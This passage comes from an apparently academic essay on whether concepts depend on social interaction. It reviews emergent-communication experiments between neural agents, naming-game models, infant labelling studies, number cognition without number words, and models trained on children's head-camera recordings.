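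A learner that only watched people could learn to predict that broken promises lead to complaints and apologies. Philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether it would then understand that the speaker *ought* to have kept the promise, or only that people act as if this were so. The social account is most convincing for concepts like promising, because making and accepting promises may be part of understanding them. This argument does not extend to cups, because a person can lift a cup without anyone else's agreement.

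There are also practical reasons to give a machine social concepts. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a world model meant to keep AI systems safe has to cover the social world, because an AI can do harm there as well as in the physical world. The model would also need a "common ground", the understanding that a system and its user share. Worden does not conclude from this that physical concepts depend on social ones.

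### Is the idea of a thing taught?

Wallis (2026) goes further than most versions of the social account, claiming in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* that infants learn to see the world as made up of things because adults teach them words.

Wallis starts from an imaginary community of builders in Wittgenstein's *Brown Book*. A bricklayer calls out "block" or "slab", and a child brings the right one. The child only has to tell the two sounds apart and connect each with a way of carrying something. Wallis says that the child has a *detector*, which reacts to a pattern, but does not yet *recognise* slabs, which would mean matching the pattern to an entity in a model of the world. The bricklayer assumes that the child is thinking about slabs and, by treating the child accordingly, teaches the child to do so. Wallis explains object permanence similarly. A robot with a memory could learn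 that when its ambulance detector goes off at one window, it will soon go off at the next, without any idea of an ambulance that exists in between.

The proposal has very little evidence behind it. The builders are fictional, and Wallis reports no experiment, only a second-hand observation from a history of Soviet psychology. A researcher showed an illiterate peasant a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which of them could go by the same name. The man included the log with the tools, because tools are no use without wood. Wallis takes this to show that he thought in terms of activities, such as building, rather than kinds of thing. He may have, but he also easily treated the four objects as separate things. And because he could already speak, his answers are not evidence of how people see the world before they learn words.

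Evidence from learners without language counts against Wallis's proposal. Chicks recognised an object from new angles, and a network trained on children's recordings separated objects from their surroundings without any names. Wallis could reply that these are only detectors, but then the proposal is hard to test until someone specifies what a learner with the idea of a thing can do that a set of detectors cannot. One candidate is keeping track of two identical cups when they swap places. Wallis also accepts that different cultures divide the world in roughly similar ways, and attributes this to activities that all humans share. If shared activities have that much influence, teaching may matter less than the proposal suggests.

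A narrower and more plausible claim is that names lead learners to prefer some groupings over others, such as grouping a hammer with a saw rather than a log. Researchers could test this by giving several learners the same scenes and requiring only some of them to agree on names.

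## What happens when machines must agree on names

If names lead learners to better groupings, machines that must agree on names should form better concepts than machines that learn alone. Researchers have built games in which machines must agree on names since the 1990s. In the Talking Heads experiment, which the computer scientist Luc Steels started in 1999, software agents used cameras to look at coloured shapes on a whiteboard. One agent chose a shape and sent a word for a feature that set it apart, such as being on the left, inventing a word if it had none. The other agent guessed the shape, and if it guessed wrong, the first pointed to the correct one. Over many games the agents developed a shared vocabulary. But Steels chose in advance which features they could use, such as position and colour, so the experiment could not test whether agreeing on names helps a learner discover features.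 Later experiments use neural networks that start from photographs or video.

### A beaver or a bayonet

Most of these experiments use a referential game, in which one agent sends a message so that another can pick out the right item. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt a game that Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues published in 2017. Two networks, the Sender and the Receiver, get the same two photographs of different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The Sender is told which photograph is the target and sends one of 100 symbols. The Receiver gets the symbol and the photographs, which are in random order, and picks a photograph. If it picks the target, both networks get a reward of 1.

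Both networks receive each photograph as a list of 4,096 numbers from a vision network that has already learned to classify images. The Sender turns these lists into its own representations, compares them, gives each symbol a probability, and draws one according to those probabilities. The Receiver represents the photographs and the symbol in its own space, and is more likely to pick a photograph that matches the symbol more closely. The networks are never told what a symbol should mean, but training makes rewarded choices more probable. If the Sender happens to send symbol 17 for a beaver and the Receiver picks the beaver, both become slightly more likely to do the same again.

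In a harder version, the Receiver sees different photographs from the Sender, but of the same two kinds of thing. The Sender then has to describe, for example, one beaver to a Receiver looking at another, which should discourage messages about the details of a single picture.

### Agreement about random numbers

To find out how playing the game changed the networks' representations, Bouchacourt and Baroni calculated how similar every pair of test photographs was for the Sender and for the Receiver, then correlated the two sets of similarities. In the 96 of 100 runs in which the networks learned the easier game, the correlation was 0.98, so the two networks represented the photographs in almost exactly the same way. But the correlation between either network's similarities and those of the original features was only 0.33.

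This was surprising because the original features already grouped photographs by kind, and the networks partly destroyed that grouping even though they could have won by keeping it. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original features and −0.27 in the Sender's representation. The similarity between photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. On average, photographs of the same kind became less alike. They should have become more alike if the networks had stopped distinguishing one beaver from another because the game never required it, which was one possible explanation for the change.

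The researchers then replaced the photographs with lists of random numbers, which contain no objects. Networks trained on the easier game still succeeded 95 per cent of the time and those trained on the harder one 87 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A simple rule shows how this is possible. Suppose symbol 17 means "the target has the higher value in position 40 of the list" and symbol 18 means "the target has the lower value". Two networks that follow this rule will win whether the inputs are beavers, bayonets or noise. Both must use position 40, which would make their representations alike, but neither needs any information about what a beaver is. The real networks probably use something more complicated, but they seem to compare the two inputs in this way. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which of two random lists was the target, the Sender's most probable symbol changed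 in more than 99 per cent of cases.

They conclude that the networks captured no conceptual properties in either version of the game. That seems right for the easier version but too strong for the harder one. The networks learned the harder game in only 19 of 100 runs. But the best network won 83 per cent of rounds on new photographs, which it could not have done without some feature that different pictures of a beaver tend to share. Photographs from the same broad class, such as mammals or furniture, also became slightly more alike.

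In the easier game, the two networks respond to the same input and adjust to each other's responses, but they settle on a property that has little to do with the thing in the picture. This is still a reason for caution about any account on which triangulation determines what a thought is about, although Davidson had conversation in mind, not single symbols.

### Making the shortcut fail

In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, Mihai and Hare (2021) looked for changes to the game that would make such shortcuts less useful. In their version, based on a game by Serhii Havrylov and Ivan Titov, the Sender sees one small photograph and sends up to five symbols, and the Receiver has to find that photograph among 128. The networks can win by turning the pixels into a code that identifies the picture without describing its contents.

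Mihai and Hare measured how well the messages described objects by counting how many of the Receiver's top five choices belonged to the same class as the target, such as cars. A message that perfectly identified both the picture and its class would score 5. A message that identified the picture but carried no information about its class would score about 1.4, which is 1 for the target and 0.4 for other pictures that share its class by chance. Networks that learned to see while playing the game scored only 1.5, although they found the right picture 94 per cent of the time. Networks with a frozen vision system already trained on labelled photographs scored 1.86.

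Adding random noise to the Sender's picture made almost no difference. When Mihai and Hare instead cropped the picture and changed its colours separately for each agent, so that the two never received the same pixels, the score of the networks that learned to see during the game rose from 1.5 to 2.00, but their success at finding the picture fell to 72 per cent. The score reached 2.05 when Mihai and Hare instead rotated the Sender's picture, added noise to it, and made the Sender work out the rotation as a second task. Working out the rotation requires some knowledge of the object shown, such as which way up a car should be.

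These changes helped, but probably not because of the second agent. Mihai and Hare took the crops and colour changes from SimCLR, a method that trains a single network to give similar representations to two altered copies of one picture. They also took the rotation task from research on single networks. In both cases a researcher chose which differences the learner should ignore, and a network learning alone can benefit from the same choice.

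### Names that the listener can refuse

In both games, the agents learn from a reward whether they have understood each other. Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, object that children rarely learn words this way. A child and an adult usually look at the same thing, which psychologists call joint attention, before the adult names it. Their game therefore has no rewards, but it assumes the two agents know they are looking at the same object.

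Each agent forms an internal state from its own view of the object and keeps its own record of which states go with which names. The speaker proposes a name, choosing names that fit its own state more often. The listener compares the proposal with the name it currently uses and accepts it with probability

r = min(1, P(z | w′) / P(z | w)),

where z is the listener's internal state, w′ is the proposed name and w is its current name. P(z | w′) is the probability of being in that state when looking at something called w′, according to the listener's own record. After going through all the objects, the listener updates its record and its categories, and the agents swap roles.

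Suppose two robots are looking at a cup, which they can call *ka* or *bo*. The listener has grouped the cup with other tall things that have handles, and currently calls it *bo*. Two of the ten things it calls *ka* are tall with handles, as are five of the ten it calls *bo*. The speaker proposes *ka*, so the listener will accept with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, gets 0.3, and accepts. It now calls eleven things *ka*, three of them tall with handles, and nine things *bo*, four of them tall with handles. The next time the speaker proposes *ka* for such an object, the probability will be 0.27/0.44, or about 0.61. If the listener had started with *ka* and the speaker had proposed *bo*, the ratio would have been 2.5, and the listener would certainly have accepted.

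The formula comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly. Taniguchi and colleagues proved that the game as a whole is a case of this algorithm. In the long run, the agents use each name as often as they would if someone could see both agents' evidence and combine it.

The cup example shows how. If the two names are equally common and the speaker's state fits *ka* three times as well as *bo*, the speaker proposes *ka* 75 per cent of the time. If the robots repeat this round with the listener's original record, the listener switches from *bo* to *ka* with probability 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, and from *ka* to *bo* with probability 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. It therefore ends up using *ka* 0.30/0.55, or 55 per cent, of the time. Someone with access to both robots would combine the speaker's odds of 3 to 1 for *ka*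 with the listener's odds of 5 to 2 for *bo*, and get 6 to 5 for *ka*, which is also 55 per cent.

Taniguchi and colleagues tested the game on handwritten digits, which one agent saw upright and the other tilted 45 degrees. Neither agent had labels or pretrained vision. Both agents' categories matched the true digits with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. Agents that never communicated scored 0.65 and 0.68. Agents that accepted every name scored about the same as those that never communicated, and did clearly worse in a test with photographs of fruit, because they copied a partner whose categories were still poor. So communication without rewards can improve an agent's categories, provided the listener checks each name against what it sees.

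As a further control, the researchers ran a version that chose names by looking directly at both agents' internal states. It scored 0.81 on the digits and 0.74 on the fruit, close to the scores of the two communicating agents. A single machine with two cameras could therefore have done about as well. The improvement came from the second view of each digit, which the game let the agents share without access to each other's internal states.

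People may accept names in a similar way. In *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023) had ten pairs of people in separate rooms sort coloured circles, propose names for them, and accept or reject each other's proposals. The formula predicted their decisions better than four simpler rules, including one that accepts names at a constant rate. But the participants already had colour concepts and a language, so the experiment can't show where such concepts come from.

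### A whole society as one learner

Some of the same researchers have turned the naming game into a general theory of language. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and changes its internal states to reduce its errors. Their theory, collective predictive coding, extends this idea to groups. In this theory, a community develops a language that helps its members, taken together, predict what each of them perceives.

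Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, write this down as a single quantity that the group reduces. (The paper also claims that language models learn a collective world model from text.) Leaving out the agents' actions, it is

F = KL[q(m | z) ‖ p(m)] + Σ_k ( E[−log p(x_k | z_k)] + KL[q(z_k | x_k) ‖ p(z_k | m)] ).

Here x_k is what agent k observes, z_k is its internal state, z is all the agents' states together, and m is the shared message. KL measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. The first term penalizes a message that depends on what the agents perceive. The second is each agent's error in predicting its own observations. The third is the gap between the state an agent infers from what it observes and the state it would expect from the message. If everyone calls an object a cup but one robot's internal state is typical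 of bowls, this gap is large. The group can close it by changing the name, or the robot can close it by changing its idea of what cups look like.

On this account, a name is the group's best guess about a hidden variable, and the group reaches it through conversation, a form of Bayesian inference distributed across members who have no access to each other's internal states. *Beyond Individuals* (Taniguchi, 2025), a short commentary, describes individuals building internal models while the group builds a language. It treats it as an open question whether human conversation performs this inference.

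The theory assumes that each agent can already infer a state from its own observation, without any message, which the formula writes as q(z_k | x_k). The message only connects states that the agents already have. Accepted names do feed back into perception, and in the digit experiment they drew an agent's representations of the same digit closer together. But an agent that could not tell a cup from a bowl at all would have no evidence to contribute. The naming game also assumes joint attention, so it can't explain how two agents come to attend to the cup and not to the light that reaches them both, which is what Davidson wanted triangulation to explain.

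### Agents with different vision

Two agents can agree more easily if their vision is identical. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) paired agents with different vision networks. They froze these pretrained networks, so only the parts that produced and interpreted messages could learn. The agents described everyday photographs with sequences of five symbols, and the listener used an approximate version of the acceptance formula. The researchers then tested, on new photographs, whether one agent's message identified the right image out of ten in the other's representation. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

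When both agents used the same network, DINOv2 (a successor to DINO), messages picked out the right image 75.5 per cent of the time. This fell to 62.0 per cent when one agent used a smaller DINOv2, and to 35.5 per cent when one used a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images. In this last pairing, the two networks' measures of image similarity were almost uncorrelated (0.07), and the agents ended up with fewer and vaguer shared messages. Those messages also reflected DINOv2's similarities more than the other network's.

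The middle pairing also served for tests of the acceptance rule:

| How the listener treats proposals | Right image out of ten | Similarity of the two agents' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance formula | 62.0% | 0.87 |
| Accepts every proposal | 15.8% | 0.77 |
| Accepts at random, at about the same rate as the formula | 10.0% | 0.01 |
| Never accepts | 9.8% | 0.04 |

Agents that accepted everything agreed quite well by using only three or four different messages for all the photographs, compared with about 90 under the formula. As in the game with random numbers, agreement did not guarantee meaningful messages. There were only three runs per condition, but the differences between the rules are large.

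The experiment shows that two agents can share only as much as their separate vision networks have in common. Because those networks could not change, it doesn't show whether talking would alter what the agents see.

### Which object is heavier?

A video of a ball bouncing can reveal its elasticity, which a photograph can't show. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tests whether agents can develop messages about such hidden properties. In the main experiment, simulated balls that differ in elasticity and friction roll down a ramp and bounce. A sender watches each video and sends two symbols, with five choices for each. A receiver gets the messages about two balls and must decide which is more elastic and which has more friction.

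If one symbol comes to stand for elasticity and the other for friction, the messages should also work for combinations of the two that the agents have never encountered. This division developed in 54 per cent of 80 runs. In one run where it did, Kaszyński blanked out single symbols during a related task. Accuracy fell by about 15 points when the task needed the property that the blanked symbol stood for, and by less than 3 points when it did not. This resembles the separation test, applied to the parts of a message.

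The number of agents made a large difference. When four senders divided up the frames of each video, their messages separated the two properties in all 80 runs, and accuracy on new combinations rose from 77 to 98 per cent. Which frames each sender received hardly mattered. Kaszyński attributes the improvement to having several independent agents rather than to message length, because a single sender with four symbols reached only 87 per cent and separated the properties in 35 per cent of runs. But the four senders used two symbols each, or eight per video, so the right comparison would be a single sender with eight symbols. The senders also send messages only to one shared receiver, never to one another, so they could just as well be four parts of a single machine.

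Kaszyński repeated the test on real video from Physics 101, a collection of laboratory recordings of objects with known masses. In one set of recordings, objects hang from a spring, and heavier ones stretch it further. For objects new to the agents, the receiver identified the heavier of two with 85.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.9 per cent when the senders saw only one frame. Bigger objects are often heavier, so Kaszyński also removed the part of mass that volume predicts, and the agents still reached 80.1 per cent. These controls are fairly convincing evidence that the messages carried information about mass, not only appearance.

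On real video, however, adding agents did little to improve the accuracy of the messages. Four senders did slightly worse than two at comparing masses. In recordings of falling objects, the agents had to compare both mass and bounciness. Going from one sender to four raised the share of runs with separate symbols for the two properties from 20 to 90 per cent, but accuracy rose only from 51 to 53 per cent.

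### What the vision networks already contained

Kaszyński's results also show how much the agents depended on the vision networks. In another simulation, two identical-looking balls collide, and only their speeds afterwards reveal which is heavier. Four senders reached 87.4 per cent accuracy with V-JEPA 2, which had learned from video, and 77.7 per cent with DINOv2, which had learned from still images. Networks that compared the same features directly, without messages, reached 88.0 and 78.7 per cent. So the messages conveyed nearly all the relevant information in the features but added none. When Kaszyński let DINOv2 keep learning during the ramp game, accuracy on new combinations fell by about ten points.

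The training also supplied the properties. Kaszyński writes that nobody told the agents that elasticity or friction exist, and the senders never received their values. But the receiver learned from correct answers about which ball had more of each, and those answers shaped the senders' training. Part of each sender had also learned from the same answers before any communication began. The experiment therefore shows that agents can develop a code for properties that their training rewards, but not that the need to communicate leads them to discover those properties.

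Communication lost information when the agents had to name categories. A sender saw a photograph, and the receiver had to choose its category from five. With categories that were new to them, the agents were right 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Matching each photograph to the most similar features, without any messages, was right 50.2 per cent of the time. The agents had apparently memorised codes for the categories they trained on, while the vision network's features already grouped the new ones reasonably well.

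The digit experiment, in which the agents had to learn to see from scratch, is therefore the best evidence here that interaction can improve concepts. Even there, a machine with access to both views did about as well, and the researchers had set the number of names to ten. These results support the weakest claim about social interaction, that it makes concepts more reliable, but mostly because another agent may have seen something the learner missed. A second camera could supply much of that missing information, but it could not supply a shared name, which can be useful even when it adds nothing to what either agent sees. For example, a robot that can already recognise cups still has to learn what people call them before it can pass one on request.

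## What naming and teaching add in childhood

Children start learning words while they are still learning about the things the words stand for, so it is hard to tell how much the words contribute. To find out, psychologists have tested infants who do not yet talk, varied the names that infants hear, and studied adults who never learned words for exact numbers. The results differ a good deal between kinds of concept.

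### A rod behind a block

Infants have expectations about physical objects before they know any names. *On the Computational Modeling of Meaning* (Kennington, 2023) lists four, drawn from the work of the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke: objects hold together, continue to exist when out of sight, are solid, and can act on each other by contact.

In one of the best-known experiments, published in 1983, Spelke and Philip Kellman showed four-month-olds a rod moving from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants grew bored, the researchers removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that they had expected a single rod. When the rod had stayed still behind the block, the infants showed no such preference.

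So these infants seem to have grouped the visible ends by their shared motion, as researchers did when they extracted objects from the zero-shot world model. But the infants may have learned to do this in their first four months. In a later experiment by Alan Slater and colleagues, newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as if they had taken the two ends for separate things. The experiments also can't show what an infant would expect if it had grown up without adults who hold things out and move them around. Chicks raised alone provide better evidence on that point, but the evidence applies only to chicks.

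### One name for all, or one for each

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews a century of research on how language affects human perception and thought. It reports that twelve-month-olds form categories more readily when someone names the examples, and that three-month-olds do so when they hear a word but not when they hear a tone. In a typical experiment, an infant sees several animals of one kind while hearing the same word for each, and then sees a new animal of that kind next to an animal of another kind. If infants reliably look longer at one of the two, they must have noticed a difference.

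*A principled link between object naming and representation is available to infants* (LaTourrette, Chan and Waxman, 2023) tested the memories of 55 twelve-month-olds and 96 seven-month-olds. All the infants saw the same objects, but some heard one name for all of them and others heard a different name for each. A shared name led infants to remember what the objects had in common and forget the details of each one, while separate names had the opposite effect. Since the objects were the same, the names must have changed what the infants remembered.

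Infants can form categories without names. Althaus and Plunkett (2015), in *Categorization in infancy*, tracked twelve-month-olds' eyes as they looked at members of an invented category. Some parts of the objects varied a lot and others hardly at all. Infants learned the category whether or not they heard a label. In silence, only the variability of the parts determined where they looked. But with a label, the infants who attended more to the shared parts categorised better, and this attention continued after the labels stopped. The label changed the features that infants used to sort the objects, which are part of their conception of the category, but perhaps not the concept itself.

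Names can also affect how many objects an infant thinks there are. In a 2002 study by Fei Xu, nine-month-olds watched a toy duck come out from one side of a screen and go back, then a ball do the same on the other side. Xu then removed the screen to show one or two objects. Infants who had heard "a duck" and "a ball" looked longer than expected at a single object, as if one were missing. Infants who had heard "a toy" both times did not, nor did those who had heard two different tones. *14- to 16-Month-Olds Attend to Distinct Labels in an Inductive Reasoning Task* cites further evidence that distinct labels help infants tell objects apart.

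When an infant is unsure whether it has seen one thing or two, hearing a second name is evidence that there are two. This resembles the re-identification test, and it is a clear case of another person's words improving a learner's judgment. The benefit is temporary, because infants usually pass tests like Xu's without names by about twelve months, and younger ones have passed simpler versions. The experiment also does not show that the infants had acquired a concept of ducks, since they only needed to take two names as a sign of two kinds.

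### Thirteen cups or fourteen

Most people can see at a glance that there are three cups on a table, but they have to count to tell thirteen from fourteen. Counting depends on a list of number words, which a child has to learn from someone.

The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In a study that Michael Frank and colleagues published in 2008, Pirahã adults laid out balloons to match a row of spools. They did this almost perfectly when they could see the spools and pair each one with a balloon, but they made mistakes with larger numbers when the researchers hid the spools first. Xie and Alanwar conclude that number words are a technology for storing quantities. The matching result is less certain than they suggest, though, because Caleb Everett and Keren Madora later found errors in another village even when the objects stayed in view.

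*Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* reports mixed evidence from other groups. Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, people matched quantities exactly only up to about the number they could count to, although the task required no words. But Australian children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, which lack words for high exact numbers, did as well on exact-number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne. They often used how the objects were arranged, which the Melbourne children rarely did. So people can keep track of an exact quantity in more than one way, at least for the quantities in those tasks.

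Researchers can also be wrong about which words a language has. Earlier accounts held that speakers of Awetý, another Amazonian language, could count only to five or ten. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) reports a conventional system of 20 number expressions and uses it to test 12 speakers on 13 tasks.

The Pirahã differ from people elsewhere in more than their words, including in schooling and the use of money. Deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up without a conventional sign language provide a closer comparison. They communicate with hearing relatives through gestures they invented, called homesign. As *The counting principle makes number words unique* points out, they live in a numerate culture and deal with numbers when they handle money, but never learned to recite a list of numbers. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues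 tested four of them in a study published in 2011. The four used their fingers to communicate about quantities, but for sets of more than three, they often held up only approximately the right number. They also made errors when matching larger sets.

The study included only four people, and they had missed much else besides number words. Still, the result suggests that a lifetime among people who count is not enough to acquire exact large numbers, and that a learner also needs a list of number words or some substitute for it. Learners usually get this tool from other people, but someone alone could keep a tally with pebbles, and the first people to count can't have learned how from a teacher.

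### Whose toy is the *modi*?

A name is useful only if the child knows what it refers to. In experiments Dare Baldwin published in the early 1990s, infants aged about 16 to 19 months played with a new toy. While each infant was looking at it, the experimenter looked at a different toy and said a made-up name. The infants did not attach the name to the toy they were looking at, and by about 18 months they attached it to the toy the experimenter had been looking at.

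This is close to what Davidson meant by triangulation, since the infant uses another person's response to find the object they should both attend to. But Baldwin's infants could already see the two toys as separate objects. They relied on the speaker to learn which toy had the name, and the experiment doesn't show that they needed her help to have a concept of either toy.

A recorded voice may not have the same effect. *Distinct Labels Attenuate 15-Month-Olds’ Attention to Shape in an Inductive Inference Task* describes work by Keates and Graham on whether 16-month-olds use a shared name to infer that two objects share a hidden property. The infants did so only when a live speaker used the word as a noun in a phrase that clearly named the object. When the word came from a recording, they ignored it and judged by appearance. This suggests that infants treat a name as information that someone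 means to give them.

The best-known comparison of live and recorded speakers, a 2003 study by Patricia Kuhl and colleagues, tested whether infants could tell foreign speech sounds apart. According to Xie and Alanwar, infants can distinguish many such sounds at six months and lose most of this ability by twelve. In the study, Mandarin speakers read and played with nine-month-old American infants in twelve sessions of about 25 minutes each. Afterwards, the infants could tell apart two Mandarin sounds about as well as infants in Taiwan could. Other infants received the same material from a video or an audio recording and learned nothing measurable. An infant can distinguish two sounds without connecting either to a thing, so the study is not evidence about concepts, although writers sometimes cite it as evidence that learning needs a social partner. It also doesn't show whether the infants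 learned because the speakers responded to them or because infants pay more attention to people than to screens.

### Sixty-one hours from one head camera

A computer model can learn from recordings of a child's life without taking part in it. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore now and then between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage covered about 1 per cent of the child's waking time and yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from adults talking to the child.

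One network turns a frame into a vector. It had learned to see from this child's video alone, without labels, and the researchers froze nearly all of it. Another network gives each word a vector and averages the words of an utterance. Training then brings together the vectors of frames and utterances that occurred at the same time and pushes other pairs apart. For a batch of N pairs, one half of the quantity that it minimises is

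L = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(v_i · u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(v_i · u_j / τ) ],

where v_i is the vector of frame i, u_j is the vector of utterance j, and τ is a small constant. The other half swaps the roles of frames and utterances.

Suppose a batch contains a frame of a ball, and the frame's products with three utterances are 0.3 for its own, "you want the ball", and 0.2 and 0.1 for the others. With τ at 0.07, the frame's own utterance gets 77 per cent of the total, and training adjusts the vectors to increase this share. The training data don't mark which word in the utterance matters. But "you" and "want" appear with frames of all kinds, while "ball" appears with balls more often than chance would predict, so over many examples only the vector for "ball" moves towards the vectors for frames of balls.

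Vong and colleagues tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures. They counted the answer as correct if the right picture's vector was the closest to the word's. The pictures were frames from the child's own recordings, showing 22 familiar kinds of thing, and photographs of 64 kinds of object on a white background. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Model | Child's own surroundings | New photographs |
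|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with an untrained vision network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The shuffled version shows that the information is in the timing of speech. On the child's own surroundings, the model came close to CLIP despite being trained on so little data. On new photographs it was far behind CLIP, and it got more than half the answers right for only 16 of the 64 kinds of object.

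Its mistakes resemble those of the learner that never sees a bare saucer. The adults mostly talked about the child's hands when the child was playing with sand, so the model connected "hand" with sand and fails the separation test for that word. A parent who held up a hand and named it would soon have fixed the error. Vong and colleagues estimate that a directly labelled picture is worth at least seven examples from natural speech, which suggests roughly how much explicit teaching could reduce the number of examples needed.

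### Other children, one pass and a harder test

The 2024 study used data from only one child, who might have been a lucky choice. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) automatically transcribed about 500 hours of video from three children and trained separate models on each child's data. On a new test with 41 categories, the best models for the three children scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent, where guessing would again score 25. For the first child, they also trained a model only on videos that had not supplied any of the test frames. It scored 57 per cent on the original 22 categories, so memorised scenes do not explain the result. Training on three and a half times more data than in the 2024 study raised the score only to 63 per cent.

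Vong and Lake watched some of the videos and noticed that the third child's parents often talked to each other about things that were not in view. They suggested this as a reason for the child's lower score. They note that children can learn words by overhearing, but usually when the words relate to what the child can see.

Another objection is that the original model went through its data up to 400 times in random order, whereas a child lives through each day once. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the first child's recordings in chronological order. A plain version of the method dropped to 27.5 per cent, barely above chance. Their own system, which divides the video into events about three minutes long and keeps replaying stored examples, scored 43.4 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for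 their version of the original training. However, its two memory stores can hold up to 60 per cent of the whole stream, so its training is still far from living through each day once. The zero-shot world model lost little from a single ordered pass, which suggests that learning to match words is harder this way than learning how things move.

Other variations have made less difference. *Objects Before Words* (2026) reports modest gains from a model that tracks candidate objects over several frames before matching speech to them. In *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, Shi, Cai and Stefanov (2025) trained a vision network on short clips by hiding the regions that fall in the eyes' blind spots. This worked about as well as hiding random regions, but networks trained on still images recognised the child's objects better than either.

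Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) report the most discouraging results in *EgoBabyVLM*. They trained two kinds of model on 863 hours from BabyView, the collection of children's recordings also used for the zero-shot world model. The models scored 53.6 and 50.5 per cent on a two-choice test, where guessing would score 50 per cent. The test covers nouns, adjectives and grammar, including rare words from the training speech. The same kinds of model scored 66.5 and 61.9 per cent after training on a similar amount of material from ordinary captioned pictures.

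This is consistent with the earlier results, because those tests covered only common nouns and the best scores came from scenes in the child's own surroundings, but it shows how narrow the success was. Lin and colleagues blame the loose connection between what children see and what they hear. On a scale from 0 to 1, their measure of this connection was 0.92 for captioned pictures and 0.01 for the children's recordings. As they mismatched more captions, the scores fell steadily, reaching chance when all the captions were wrong.

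They also tested whether training with speech improved the models' vision, as it should if names help a network form better visual categories, the way they seem to help infants. It rarely did, and on some tasks the models got worse. The training methods may be at fault, but these models don't support the idea that naming improves a learner's concepts.

### What the recordings already contain

None of these models interacts with anyone, but their data, like the zero-shot world model's, contain by-products of interaction. These include well-timed names, such as when a child holds a ball in front of the camera and an adult notices and says "ball". Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's actions, attention and social engagement contributed to their model's success. The lower score for the child whose parents talked about other things fits this explanation, but three children are too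 few to establish it.

The 2024 result shows that a learner can match many words to things without taking part in the conversation, provided somebody else did. Such a model would probably also fail Baldwin's test, because it would connect the name with the toy in front of the camera. Lin and colleagues list gaze, pointing, joint attention, action and a longer memory among the things future models may need. A model could learn to use a speaker's gaze from video alone, but it would have to interact with someone to point at a thing and hear its name.

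To measure what the interaction contributed, researchers could divide a family's recordings into two equal sets, one of speech about things the child was holding or looking at and the other of speech between adults. If the named things were equally visible in both sets and a model still learned far more from the first, the difference would measure how much adults help by timing their words to suit the child.

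### Does a word create a concept or point to one?

Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index into a codebook, a table that speaker and listener share. The word "car" points to an entry that each person has filled in from experience, and these entries differ from person to person. In research they cite, a group of 100 people had between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for a common noun such as "penguin", although each person assumed everyone else shared theirs. On this view, other people are essential for the index, but the content comes mostly from the senses.

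There is good evidence that some concepts don't require words. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs by whether they contain a person, and then sort new ones correctly. People with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language through brain damage, can still do arithmetic and reason about what others think. Their abilities show that thinking can continue without language, but don't show that it could have developed without language, because these people had language when they acquired their concepts.

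Words affect perception, but often only while people are using them. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers are faster to distinguish two blues when the boundary between the words lies between them. The advantage disappears if they do a verbal task at the same time. If learning the words had permanently changed how they saw blue, the task should have made no difference. Some effects have also shrunk or vanished in replications. Describing a face in words makes people worse at recognising it later. In the original experiments, recognition fell by 22 to 25 percentage points, but it fell by only 4 across 31 laboratories when people gave the description straight after seeing the face. Several teams failed to reproduce a well-known finding that colour words mainly affect perception in the right half of the visual field.

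I think the index account is broadly right for cups and ducks, though names influence which features an infant attends to. It fits exact numbers less well. If the homesigners already had a concept of exactly seven and lacked only a sign for it, they should have been able to match seven objects reliably. Learning the count list seems to help build the number concepts that its words refer to.

Concepts of other people's minds may be another exception. Xie and Alanwar describe deaf children in Nicaragua who came together at a newly expanded school and turned their homesigns into a full language. Adults who had learned only its early form as children did worse on false-belief tasks, such as predicting where someone will look for a cup that another person has secretly moved. As signers learned more words for mental states, their understanding of false beliefs improved.

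The Nicaraguan evidence gives some support to Davidson's view that the concept of belief requires language. It seems to conflict with his further claim that nobody can have beliefs without that concept, because adults who did poorly on false-belief tests still appeared to have many ordinary beliefs about cups and cupboards. A defender could reply that someone can do poorly on the test and still have the concept. It is also unclear whether the new words themselves helped or whether people who had them simply talked more about what others think.

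## Text as a record of other people's interaction

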